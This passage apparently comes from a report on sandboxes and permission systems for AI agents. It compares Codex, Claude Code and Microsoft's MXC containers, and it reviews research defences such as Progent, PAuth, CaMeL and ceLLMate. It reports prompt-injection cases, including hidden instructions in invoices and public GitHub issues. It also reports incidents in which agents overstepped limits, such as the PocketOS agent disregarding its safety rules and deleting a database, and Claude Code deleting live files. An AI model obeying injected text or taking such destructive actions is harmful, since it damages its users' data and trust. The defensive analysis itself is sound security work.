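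OpenAI's engineers had hoped to have `codex.exe` start the test directly, without the runner, but they could not get this to work reliably. The likely reason is that the waiver DropMyRights relied on covers only restricted copies of a program's own token. `codex.exe` runs with Maria's token, and a token for the offline account is not a copy of hers, so the waiver does not cover it. The waiver does cover the runner, which already runs under the offline account.

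The runner has to be trustworthy because it starts before the restrictions apply. Since March 2026, Codex has run it from a folder where the sandbox accounts can read and run it but not modify it.

Unlike DropMyRights, both versions of the sandbox also run commands on a separate desktop by default.

Some company computers do not allow software to create local accounts or change firewall rules. On those computers, Codex can fall back to the unelevated sandbox, which still restricts writing to files but has weaker network protection. OpenAI describes this as a useful temporary option while someone fixes the setup.

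### How the protection differs from DropMyRights

| | DropMyRights, normal level | Codex, unelevated | Codex, elevated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting authority | An administrator's full token | The user's token | The token of a separate, less privileged account |
| What the restrictions remove | Administrator rights and nearly all privileges | Permission to write outside the workspace and other chosen folders | The same, and the user's identity |
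| What remains readable | All of the user's own files | All of the user's own files | Most of the user's files, through permissions added during setup |
| Network limits | None | Settings that programs can ignore | A firewall rule that blocks the offline account |
| Who sets the boundary | The user, by choosing one of three fixed levels | Codex's defaults, the user's choice of workspace and the user's settings | The same, after an administrator approves the setup |

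At its normal level, DropMyRights mainly protected the machine. Codex also protects the user's documents outside the workspace from changes. It can do this because a coding agent has an obvious place to work, whereas a browser in 2004 had no single folder that held all the files it needed to change.

This protection could have saved a developer's live files, which Claude Code deleted in September 2026. At DropMyRights' normal level, Windows would have allowed the deletions. In Codex's elevated sandbox, Windows would have blocked them, but only if the files were outside the workspace.

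In the PocketOS case, Codex's default limits might not have kept the Railway key secret, because commands can read most of the user's files. But a command running under the offline account could not have contacted Railway. If the user had allowed unrestricted internet access for the job, the deletion could still have happened.

Blocking a command's network access also does not stop the data it reads from leaving the computer. The harness sends the command's output to the model, which runs in the cloud, so if a command prints Maria's letter, the text leaves her computer.

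The sandbox confines a program only while Codex is running it. If Maria later runs code Codex wrote, it runs with her access. OpenAI's *Permissions* therefore advises treating changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive. DropMyRights had a similar gap because of the start-up list.

These comparisons are based on what Windows should block, given the tokens and access control lists that Wiesen describes. Wiesen doesn't report any attack tests or say how many accidents the sandbox prevented. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* includes praise from one developer but also reports no tests.

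### The same limits on macOS and Linux

OpenAI had less to build on macOS and Linux, because both systems have tools that attach file rules directly to a process. On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. Codex generates a file of rules for what a command may read, write or contact, and can easily generate different rules when the limits change.

On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own view of the disk. The process can read the whole disk but can write only to the workspace, excluding protected folders such as `.git`. Codex also uses seccomp, a Linux kernel feature that filters the requests a process can make to the kernel, including requests to use the network. It keeps Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts a process's access to files, as a fallback for some systems where bubblewrap does not work.

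With these tools, Codex doesn't have to edit the permissions on Maria's files. A restricted token also belongs to a process, but its SIDs matter only if a file's access control list names them, so the Windows version has to add sandbox-write to the workspace's access control list.

Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap too, but Anthropic made different choices about when and where to apply them:

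| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux, including Linux running inside Windows | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter |
| Windows itself | Restricted tokens and, in the elevated version, separate accounts | No sandbox |
| Default setting | On | Off |
| Default reading | Almost everywhere | The whole computer, except certain folders |
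| Default writing | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder |

On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which provides a Linux system within Windows. On other systems, if the user has turned the sandbox on but it cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, though the user can set it to exit instead. Codex on macOS does not run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen limits.

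Claude Code's sandbox lets an agent run `git commit`, which saves a version of the project by writing to its `.git` folder. The sandbox protects only the hooks and main settings file in that folder. Codex's Windows sandbox protects the whole folder, so in the design that Wiesen describes, `git commit` has to run outside the sandbox with the user's approval.

For network access, Claude Code uses some of the same environment variables that failed to protect Windows users in Codex's first version. These variables direct programs to a proxy, which checks the name of each site against a list of permitted ones. They work better in Claude Code because it also blocks every direct route to the internet, so a program that ignores them cannot connect.

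The proxy can also protect saved passwords and keys. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read the files that hold them. Anthropic offers a setting that gives the command a meaningless placeholder instead, and the proxy swaps in the real key when the command contacts a permitted site. The command can then use the key without being able to copy it, although it can still do whatever the key allows at that site. Chromium's broker similarly handles cookies and network requests for the renderer. The user must list each key to protect, and the proxy must decrypt the command's traffic, which currently requires an experimental setting.

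### Changes since May 2026

The Windows sandbox that Wiesen described let commands read most of Maria's files. By July, OpenAI had documented a test version of permission profiles, which are named sets of rules for files and websites. A profile can set a folder or file to read, write or deny. The more specific rule takes precedence, so Maria could deny access to her Documents folder but allow writing to a project inside it. She could also block every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

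A stricter profile denies access to the whole disk except for the workspace and the few files that common tools need. This would hide the letter to the bank from the agent. It is not the default, so it only helps people who know about it and whose tools can work with so little access. On Windows, OpenAI recommends the elevated sandbox for these profiles. The unelevated sandbox cannot enforce every combination of rules, and Codex rejects any profile that it cannot enforce.

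Profiles can also limit commands to named websites, rather than blocking or allowing all internet access. The rules check only the destination, and OpenAI warns that they cannot verify whether a permitted site is trustworthy.

In September, Codex's developers added an opt-in setting that replaces either Windows sandbox with Microsoft's new MXC containers, according to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a summary of one developer's changes. Microsoft had made MXC generally available by 9 October, according to Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026).

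*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sandbox on all three operating systems as of November. Bolin writes that OpenAI still regards training and alignment as the foundation of an agent's safety and uses the sandbox as a further layer of protection.

The sandbox and its profiles apply to commands Codex runs on the computer. They do not govern connected apps, browser control, or MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent additional tools. All three have their own controls. Bolin shows how to put an MCP server inside the sandbox with the `codex sandbox` command, which would limit the files the server could change. But if Maria connects her mail account to Codex through an app, neither the restricted token nor the firewall rule limits the messages Codex can send in her name.

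## Giving the agent its own account or container

Codex runs its commands under special accounts, but the harness still runs under Maria's. Microsoft has built ways to run a whole agent under a separate identity, so software doesn't have to start with a copy of Maria's token and remove rights from it. The access control lists on her files don't mention the agent's identity, and the agent gains access only when someone grants it to that identity.

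If the designer of a restricted token overlooks a folder, the agent can still open it, and Maria may never find out. An agent with a separate identity cannot open a folder that nobody has shared with it, so the task stops and she learns what is missing. Refusing access unless someone has granted it is another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, which they called fail-safe defaults.

### Agent accounts and the agent workspace

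Microsoft announced separate accounts for agents in October 2025, together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that uses ordinary programs by clicking, typing and scrolling. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent and the programs it operates run under a standard account, which has no administrator rights. The user can share files with that account as they would with another person who used the same PC.

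The agent works in an agent workspace. In the preview, this was a separate Windows session, the environment Windows sets up when someone logs in. The session has its own desktop, so the agent can fill in a spreadsheet in the background while Maria uses the screen. The session also keeps the agent from sending simulated keystrokes and clicks to her windows. As a side effect, people who shut down their computers while the agent was busy could see a warning that someone else was still using the PC, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

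| Resource | The agent's access in the preview |
|---|---|
| Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos | Read and write, once granted |
| The rest of Maria's profile | None, unless she authorises it |
| Programs installed for all users | Can run them |
| Folders open to every signed-in user | The same as any other user |

The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. When Microsoft began giving the feature to testers in November 2025, turning it on also gave agents access to the six folders, and the only way to block that access was to turn the feature off. In December, Microsoft changed the preview so that Windows asks for consent before giving agents access. It also added a settings page for each agent, where the user can always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. Each choice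 covers all six folders, so Maria cannot use the setting to share Documents but not Pictures.

Those six folders hold most of what people would mind losing. If Maria keeps her letter to the bank in Documents, an agent with access can read, change or delete it. The agent's separate account mainly protects the rest of her profile, where browsers keep cookies and saved passwords and where Windows keeps her start-up folder. A worm running under the agent's account could not add itself to the start-up folder. But it could save a program on her desktop or replace one in Downloads, and if Maria opened that program, it would run with her own token.

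### A policy file for each job

A separate session suits an agent that works in ordinary programs for a long time, but a coding agent runs many short commands and needs something that starts faster. In June 2026, Microsoft previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), open-source software that runs a command inside a container, an environment whose limits come from a written policy. The first stable version came out on 7 October. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends MXC's lightest option, process isolation, for coding agents.

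Microsoft's announcement of that release, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent must be able to edit the website's code repository and run the tools that build and test the site. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to learn how the site runs there. But it should not change that configuration, even if doing so looks like the fastest way to finish.

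In the format that the preview accepted, a policy for this job would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\website"],
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\build-tools", "C:\\server-config"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false }
}
```

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit a page in the repository | Succeeds |
| Run a build tool | Succeeds, because read-only access includes running programs |
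| Read the server configuration | Succeeds |
| Change the server configuration | Fails |
| Open Maria's letter to the bank | Fails, because the policy does not list it |
| Download a missing component | Fails, because the policy allows no outgoing connections |

The policy stays outside the container, so neither the model nor any code it writes can add a folder to the list. The model also cannot disregard the policy, whereas the model at PocketOS could disregard its safety rules.

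The policy in Microsoft's example still lets the agent do harm in two ways. Server configuration files often contain the password for the live database, and an agent that has read it could change the database if a later policy allowed it to connect. The agent can also write code to the repository. Once someone publishes that code, it runs on the live server, possibly with permission to change the configuration there. The container can't keep passwords out of the configuration or review code before it is published, so a developer would have to do both.

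MXC can confine a single command, a plug-in, the harness or the entire agent. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent uses it to confine the code it generates. If only the commands are confined, the harness keeps the user's access and can still use its connection to her mail account.

An agent's developer can write its policy, and so can a company's IT department. Millward reported in October that Microsoft planned to let companies manage the containers through Intune, its service for administering office computers, and *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) covered these controls in November. Maria has no IT department at home, so she would usually depend on the developer's choices there.

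### How process isolation works

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examined the source code of the June preview. On Windows, the process container is built on AppContainer, which Internet Explorer 10 had used for web pages. MXC runs a command in these steps:

1. The harness gives MXC the command and the policy.
2. MXC creates an AppContainer with its own SID, which belongs to no person or group. The same container name always produces the same SID.
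3. It gives that SID access to the files and folders in the policy.
4. It creates the process in a suspended state, so that none of the command's code runs yet, and attaches limits on things such as the clipboard and other programs' windows.
5. It lets the process run. Windows checks each request to open a file against both the user's rights and the container's.

> access allowed = access the user has ∩ access granted to the container

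This double check resembles the one at DropMyRights' constrained level, but it uses a SID made for one container instead of broad groups such as Users. That SID is much like Codex's sandbox-write, but an AppContainer limits reading as well as writing, unlike Codex's write-restricted token.

MXC has three methods for the third step and uses the strongest one available. The first passes the whole policy to a new Windows function, which builds the container. The second registers the permitted folders with a broker that handles the container's file access, but Microsoft's standard preview builds left this method out.

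The third adds entries for the container's SID to the access control lists of the real files. Microsoft's *Implementing an AppContainer* describes this as the usual way to let an AppContainer use a resource. Codex does much the same with its sandbox-write SID and leaves the entries in place. MXC removes its entries when the command ends. It also records each one on disk, so that it can finish the clean-up the next time it starts if a crash prevents it.

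### Session isolation and other options

MXC can also run a command under a separate account, an option called session isolation. Windows creates the account, shares the folders named in the policy with it, and runs the command in a new session. MXC deletes the account afterwards. Because the account has its own SID, it cannot by default read Maria's profile, her part of the registry or the secrets that Windows encrypts for her alone. Holmwood could not tell from the code exactly what else the account may do, because the part of Windows that creates it had not yet been released.

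Sharing a folder this way also shares everything inside it, so a request to share the whole C: drive would expose far more than a task needs. As an emergency measure, Microsoft's developers added a filter that drops requests to share entire drives, the Windows folder and a few other system folders. The filter compares only the text of folder names, so it would not recognise a junction that points to a protected folder. Junctions of this kind led Claude Code to delete a developer's live files in September.

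| Option on Windows | What separates the agent from the user | Status in the June preview |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | An AppContainer | Stable |
| Session isolation | A separate account and session | Experimental |
| Windows Sandbox | A disposable virtual machine | Experimental |
| WSL container | A Linux container inside a small virtual machine | Experimental |
| NanVix and Hyperlight | A very small virtual machine | Experimental |

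"Stable" meant only that developers could use an option without turning on an experimental mode. Microsoft warned in the same documentation that some policies its software generated were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any of them as a security boundary. On Windows, a policy that allowed access to a folder could not yet block access to a folder inside it.

*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes on the project, reports that by October policies on Windows could deny access to individual folders, so the website's developer could share the repository but withhold a file of passwords inside it. Microsoft removed its warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release, without changing any of the container types. The very small virtual machines were still experimental, and session isolation probably was too.

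The notes recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker. That is sensible for now, because Holmwood described how Microsoft built the containers but did not test whether a program could escape them. Any container may have a flaw that allows this, and Microsoft is developing the small virtual machines partly to make escape harder.

### Whether Codex uses MXC

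Codex can use MXC on Windows through the opt-in setting that Navigara described, and Millward listed Codex among the agents that supported MXC in October. The developer wrote in their notes that they could not confirm, from MXC's code or documentation, a claim that Codex uses MXC on Windows. This does not contradict the other reports, because the setting is in Codex's own code.

Before OpenAI added this option, Wiesen's team had rejected AppContainer because developers have to know in advance what a program will need. With MXC, the harness can instead write a different policy for every command. Microsoft's software can also find the developer tools installed on a computer and list their folders as readable. An audit mode runs a trusted program without the sandbox, records what it uses and produces a policy from the record. Microsoft's June announcement of the preview quoted Wiesen as saying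 that the work with Microsoft "allows us to explore new patterns" for running code that agents generate.

An AppContainer also solves the firewall problem that led OpenAI to create separate accounts. Holmwood found that MXC ties each firewall rule to the container's SID, which Windows Firewall can recognise, unlike the sandbox-write SID. A rule can therefore block the Git and Python processes in one container without affecting those Maria runs herself. The firewall support was unfinished in June, when Microsoft's documentation still listed filtering by destination as unsupported on Windows.

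The original objection still partly applies. Codex's default lets commands read almost any file, but an AppContainer blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. To keep its default, Codex would have to list most of the disk as readable, losing much of the container's advantage. With a shorter list, some tools would fail. This tradeoff is a good reason to offer MXC as an option first.

### What a separate identity adds

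If Maria's letter disappears while an agent is running with her token, a Windows log of file deletions will show her account whether she or the agent deleted it. If the agent has its own account, its deletions are logged under that account. This could be the main reason for a company to give an agent a separate account, since an investigator may have to find out months later who changed a customer's record.

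Microsoft's principles for agents also call for an audit log that reveals tampering, unlike the plain log files that Pirch and colleagues found in most agents. An agent running under an account without administrator rights normally cannot alter Windows' security log, so that log is more reliable evidence than the agent's own record.

Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a way to attribute actions to an agent without giving it a separate account. The agent runs in the user's session, and Windows tags its processes and tokens. This shows who acted without requiring anyone to share folders with the agent first, but tagging alone does not restrict the agent's access.

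Even a perfect log doesn't record why the agent acted. The entry for the deleted letter would be the same whether Maria asked for the deletion, the model made a mistake, or the agent followed an instruction in a borrowed file. To find out which happened, an investigator would also need the conversation and the material the agent had read.

A separate identity also makes access easier to withdraw. An agent that runs with Maria's token relies on the same entries that let her open her files, so removing them would lock her out. If the agent has its own entry, she can remove that one or disable the agent's account and keep working. Session isolation can withdraw access automatically by deleting the account when the job ends.

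Withdrawing the agent's access affects only what it does next. Windows checks access when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the file open may be able to keep using it. Withdrawal also doesn't affect copies the agent has already sent elsewhere. If the agent has copied a key, such as the one at PocketOS, disabling the agent's Windows account doesn't stop the key from working. Someone has to cancel it at the service that issued it.

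### After the files and passwords have been shared

Suppose the agent that summarises Maria's invoices for her accountant now has its own account. She shares the invoices folder with it and lets it use her mail login. One invoice still contains the fraudster's instruction.

Windows can now identify the agent, rather than Maria, as the one opening the invoices, but it still can't distinguish between the two emails. The mail service records both as Maria's because the agent has logged in as her.

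Sharing only the invoices folder would keep the fraudster from getting the letter to the bank. But under the December settings, the agent would probably have access to all of Documents, because Windows offers access to the six folders together.

Maria could instead give the agent its own mail address. The mail service could then log its messages separately, limit how many it sends or restrict it to a list of recipients. This would work well for sending a summary to one accountant but badly for answering people who expect to hear from Maria. An agent that sorts her inbox would still need access to it.

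Credentials are the hardest thing to share partially. Maria can make a folder read-only, but a password usually lets the agent do everything she can do at that service. Keys with narrower permissions help where the service offers them, and a proxy such as Claude Code's can use a key on the agent's behalf without revealing it. Both measures limit the credential itself, so they would work equally well if the agent ran under Maria's account.

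### Never more than the user

Microsoft's principles include a rule that an agent must not have permissions "exceeding that of the initiating user". In the notation of access checks:

> agent's access ⊆ user's access

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The rule prevents one kind of confused deputy, in which a person uses an agent to do something that the person has no right to do. It has no effect when the agent misuses rights that its user really has, as most of the cases so far show:

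| Case | Did the agent go beyond its user's permissions? |
|---|---|
| Deletion of the PocketOS database | No, the company could delete its own database |
| Deletion of 48,218 live files through junctions | No, the developer could delete them too |
| Maria's invoices sent to a fraudster | No, she may email them to anyone |
| Password resets on other people's Instagram accounts | Yes, the attackers had no right to those accounts |

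An agent that holds every one of Maria's rights obeys the rule perfectly, so the rule gives her no protection from the agent's mistakes.

An agent running in an AppContainer cannot open a local file that its user could not, because Windows grants each request only if the user's own rights also allow it. Windows does not apply this limit to an agent with a separate account. If an administrator shared a folder of salary records with the agent's account, the agent could read them even if the user could not, and the user could then ask it what colleagues earn. Somebody has to keep the account's permissions within the user's, and check them again whenever the user's change.

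When people share an agent, its limits also depend on who is asking. Microsoft describes company agents that serve readers, operators and administrators at once. One account with fixed rights can't suit them all, because administrator rights would let a reader use the agent to do things only administrators may do, while a reader's rights would be too narrow for administrative tasks. The system has to identify who made each request and apply that person's limits.

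Microsoft's principles also call for least privilege and for permissions that are "granular, specific and time bound". The December settings fall short of this. If Maria chooses to always allow access, the agent can read and write in all six folders during every later task, although summarising her invoices requires only read access to one folder for a few minutes.

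## Setting permissions for each task, and who decides them

Permissions for online services often come in packages as large as Microsoft's group of six folders. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. If the user signs the agent in with one of GitHub's older, broad access keys, the agent gets about 40 tools that work in every repository (code project) the user can open, and 16 of them can change things. To summarize the open issues (reported problems) in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

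The extra access matters because anyone can post an issue on a public repository. In one reported attack, an instruction hidden in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. GitHub also offers keys that can only read a single repository, and such a key would have prevented the attack. But the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which means changing code, and then to work in a different repository. The read-only key would not allow either task, and a key that did would give the agent more access than it needs for the summary.

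Researchers have therefore tried setting an agent's permissions separately for each request.

### Where to set the limit

A limit can apply to the tools an agent has, the arguments they accept, the data they return, or the places that data may go afterwards. An argument is a value the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as the recipient of an email. For Maria's invoice summary, the limits might look like this:

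| What the limit applies to | Setting for this task | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Reading files and sending mail, but no shell | Running a downloaded program |
| Arguments | Only the invoices folder, and only the accountant's address | Emailing the fraudster |
| Data returned | The supplier, date and amount from each invoice, without the rest of the text | Most hidden instructions reaching the model |
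| Destinations | Invoice data may go only to the accountant | Posting the figures on a website |

Removing tools is the simplest of these. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out that if a dangerous tool is visible to the model, a hidden instruction or a single mistake can trigger it, and proposes hiding such tools at each step until the task needs them. A system called AgenTRIM also restricts the tools available at each step. But Maria's task needs the email tool, so removing tools can't stop the agent from emailing the fraudster. Limiting the recipient can block that email while allowing the one to her accountant.

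Limiting an agent's access to data reduces what an attacker could steal. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the user's personal details in one long-lived agent. That agent would start a temporary agent for each task, pass it only the details the task requires, and discard it afterwards.

### Checking every tool call against rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe software that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every tool call with a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions. For Maria's request, the list might be:

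```
allow  read_file   when  folder = "Invoices"
allow  send_email  when  to = "accountant@example.com"
```

When the agent makes a call, Progent checks it against the rules for that tool without using a language model. It checks the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and applies the first one whose conditions fit. If none fits, Progent refuses the call and normally returns an error message with the reason, so that the agent can continue with the rest of the job. The email to the fraudster fits no rule, so Progent blocks it.

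A language model writes the rules, because Maria would not write a new list for every request. It produces the first list from her request and the available tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. Some tasks turn out to need more access than this list allows. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must read other recent emails and post a summary on Slack, a messaging service. One of those recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The legitimate need for more access and the attacker's demand for it both reach the agent as text in emails.

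Progent changes its rules in four steps:

1. After a tool call, a language model judges whether the rules might need to change. It sees the user's request and the call but not the result, so hostile text in the result cannot influence this step.
2. If a change might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
3. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refuse.
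4. If they would not, Progent adopts them at once. If they would, the change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

> change without approval: calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the old rules

Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, for example, Progent can restrict Slack messages to that name without asking. A new permission to send email would need approval.

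Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of everyday tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the material the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote the rules.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First list of rules, never changed | 2.5% |
| Rules can change, and Progent approves every expansion automatically | 1.0% |
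| Rules can change, and Progent refuses every expansion | Slightly under 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first list and every expansion | 0% |

The solver's guarantee did not contribute to the headline result of 1.0%, because in that test Progent approved everything the solver flagged. The protection came from a language model that mostly proposed sensible rules, and from strict enforcement of those rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to loosen its own restrictions. The solver can detect this loosening, but detection only helps if someone then refuses the change.

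On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. Fixed rules did somewhat worse on AgentDojo than rules that could expand. An older defence, which removed whole tools before the agent started, stopped fewer attacks than Progent and caused more tasks to fail, because it had to block a tool for every purpose or for none.

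Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. For example, a seller might use its web page to persuade a shopping agent to prefer its product. The fraudster could also get a false amount into Maria's summary, because the email containing it goes to the right person.

### Deriving the exact call from the request

Many online services give outside programs access through OAuth, the system behind the page where a person chooses whether to let an app read their calendar. OAuth can permit an agent to make bank transfers, but it ordinarily can't limit the agent to one transfer of $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement called PAuth, in which a request authorises exactly the calls needed to carry it out.

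In the main example, a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account.

1. The user's software signs the request digitally, so the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program. The model has no access to the web or other outside material, so an attacker cannot reach it with hidden instructions.
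3. Ordinary software extracts from that program the conditions for the calls this bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", a signed record of the number and where it came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

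Chase's slice amounts to this:

> transfer allowed if balance > 1,000, recipient = the Citi card, and amount = balance ÷ 4

If a hostile web page got the agent to request $301, or to name another recipient, Chase would ask the user before paying. The agent can't forge a different balance because it doesn't have Citi's signing key.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 of them based on AgentDojo. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. When the tasks spelled out every detail, all 100 ran without a question to the user. In their original wording, 29 of the 100 led to a question because they left out a detail or referred to something the agent had yet to look up. These questions are the drawback of this approach, although they only delay a task and don't end it.

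The test favoured PAuth in two ways. "Stopped" means that PAuth would have asked the user for permission, and the test did not measure how users would answer. The perfect score on legitimate tasks also depended on rewording some of them. In practice, the agent would have to open the file, copy the missing detail into the request and have the user confirm it. If Maria asked for a reply to each supplier at the address on its invoice, she would have to notice the fraudster's address in the reworded request before confirming it.

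The translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and every service involved has to pay it. Services must also adopt PAuth or rely on a trusted intermediary. They see the full text of the request, so a bank might learn what its customer had asked a shop or an airline to do.

### Keeping track of where data came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps outside text away from the model that plans the work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design, which builds on an idea Simon Willison published in 2023. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A "quarantined" model reads outside text but has no tools. The interpreter, an ordinary program, carries out the plan.

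For Maria's invoices, the plan might be:

```python
invoices = read_folder("Invoices")
summary = quarantined_model("List supplier, date and amount", invoices)
send_email("accountant@example.com", summary)
```

The privileged model finishes this plan before anything opens an invoice. When the quarantined model reads the fraudster's instruction, it can at most return a misleading summary, and it cannot add a line that sends a second email.

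A fixed plan does not help if one of the values it uses is dangerous. Suppose Maria asks the agent to reply to each supplier, and the quarantined model extracts the addresses from the invoices. The plan is correct, but one of the addresses is the fraudster's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block the replies to both the fraudster and the honest suppliers. If the labels distinguished one invoice from another, a finer policy could let each address receive only information from its own invoice, so the fraudster would learn nothing new.

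*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox permitting outgoing mail cannot make this distinction, because it does not check where a message's contents came from.

This design makes CaMeL less flexible. Shi and colleagues write that it requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how well the agent completes tasks. Their example of Alice's to-do list suggests why. CaMeL's privileged model would have to plan the work without reading the list, so it could not plan for the job's use of Slack.

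CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time, while the plan is running. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a company whose agents must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL detects this only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and costly analysis. Another rule, that the agent must resolve or escalate every incident before finishing, applies to the whole job, so it doesn't suit a check on a single call.

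CaMeLoT, their extension, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a map of every possible sequence of steps, and a program called a model checker searches the map for a sequence that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the problem and revises the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it can reject some safe plans.

### Limits on websites and on actions within them

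Chrome limits which sites an AI agent may read and which it may act on. These limits can keep an agent that is reading a forum from acting on the user's bank account. But one website can offer both harmless and harmful actions, and a limit on sites allows or blocks them together.

Separating those actions is difficult because a browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a given point on the screen might open an email or delete it. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that blocking one route to a page did not keep an agent off it. When they stopped an agent from going directly to the website Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

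Their system, ceLLMate, instead examines the requests the browser sends to each website. Adding a new login key to an account on GitLab, a service similar to GitHub, produces the same kind of request to the same address, whatever clicks lead up to it. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that lists what each request does, along with policies such as a spending limit for purchases. When the user sets a task, a language model selects the policies that fit it and fills in details such as the limit. A Chrome extension then blocks any request the policies do not allow.

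In Meng and colleagues' tests, the best models selected and filled in policies correctly more than 94% of the time. Errors in the remaining cases can block a legitimate task or leave a harmful action available. The extension blocked the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents, and increased response times by 7.25% to 15%.

ceLLMate could prevent the attack in which Trail of Bits extracted private information through an Instagram chat, because an agent that is only summarising messages doesn't need permission to send one. If the user had asked it to answer messages, the reply would be a permitted action. ceLLMate does not track whether a stranger's text influenced a request. It also protects people only on websites for which someone has written a sitemap.

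### Temporary permissions with a price

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" for agents whose needs change during a task. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, within a range its owner has approved. Each borrowed permission expires after a set time and, until then, uses up a budget that refills slowly. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all the permissions it has borrowed.

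The price depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. Read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3, and admin permission 9. The forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside, all in the same session.

> cost per minute = multiplier × total weight of the borrowed permissions

The multiplier is 1.5 when the session contains one of the three ingredients and 3 when it contains two. The system always refuses a request that would add the third. It also adds an extra amount for repeated requests.

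Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. The session already contains untrusted input, because strangers can post issues there. Borrowing permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write lets the agent make external changes, so the rate for both is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, an agent that read for six minutes before borrowing write access for another six used 93 units, including the surcharge. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. The agent can see these rates in advance, so it has a reason to choose the plan that uses fewer units.

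They also simulated an agent that follows a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrowed access to one private repository a minute and had access to eight when its remaining budget was too small for a ninth. When it tried to publish the code through a public repository, the system blocked the attempt because the session already contained untrusted input and sensitive data.

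Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the design, so the simulation is not evidence of how well the design would work. In the simulation, the ban on the combination prevented publication, and the budget did not. A program can copy a private file in seconds, so limiting how long it has access may not limit the damage. The design also assumes that the agent gets all its access through the system that issues loans. An agent that used a key left in a file, like the one at PocketOS, would bypass the prices and the ban.

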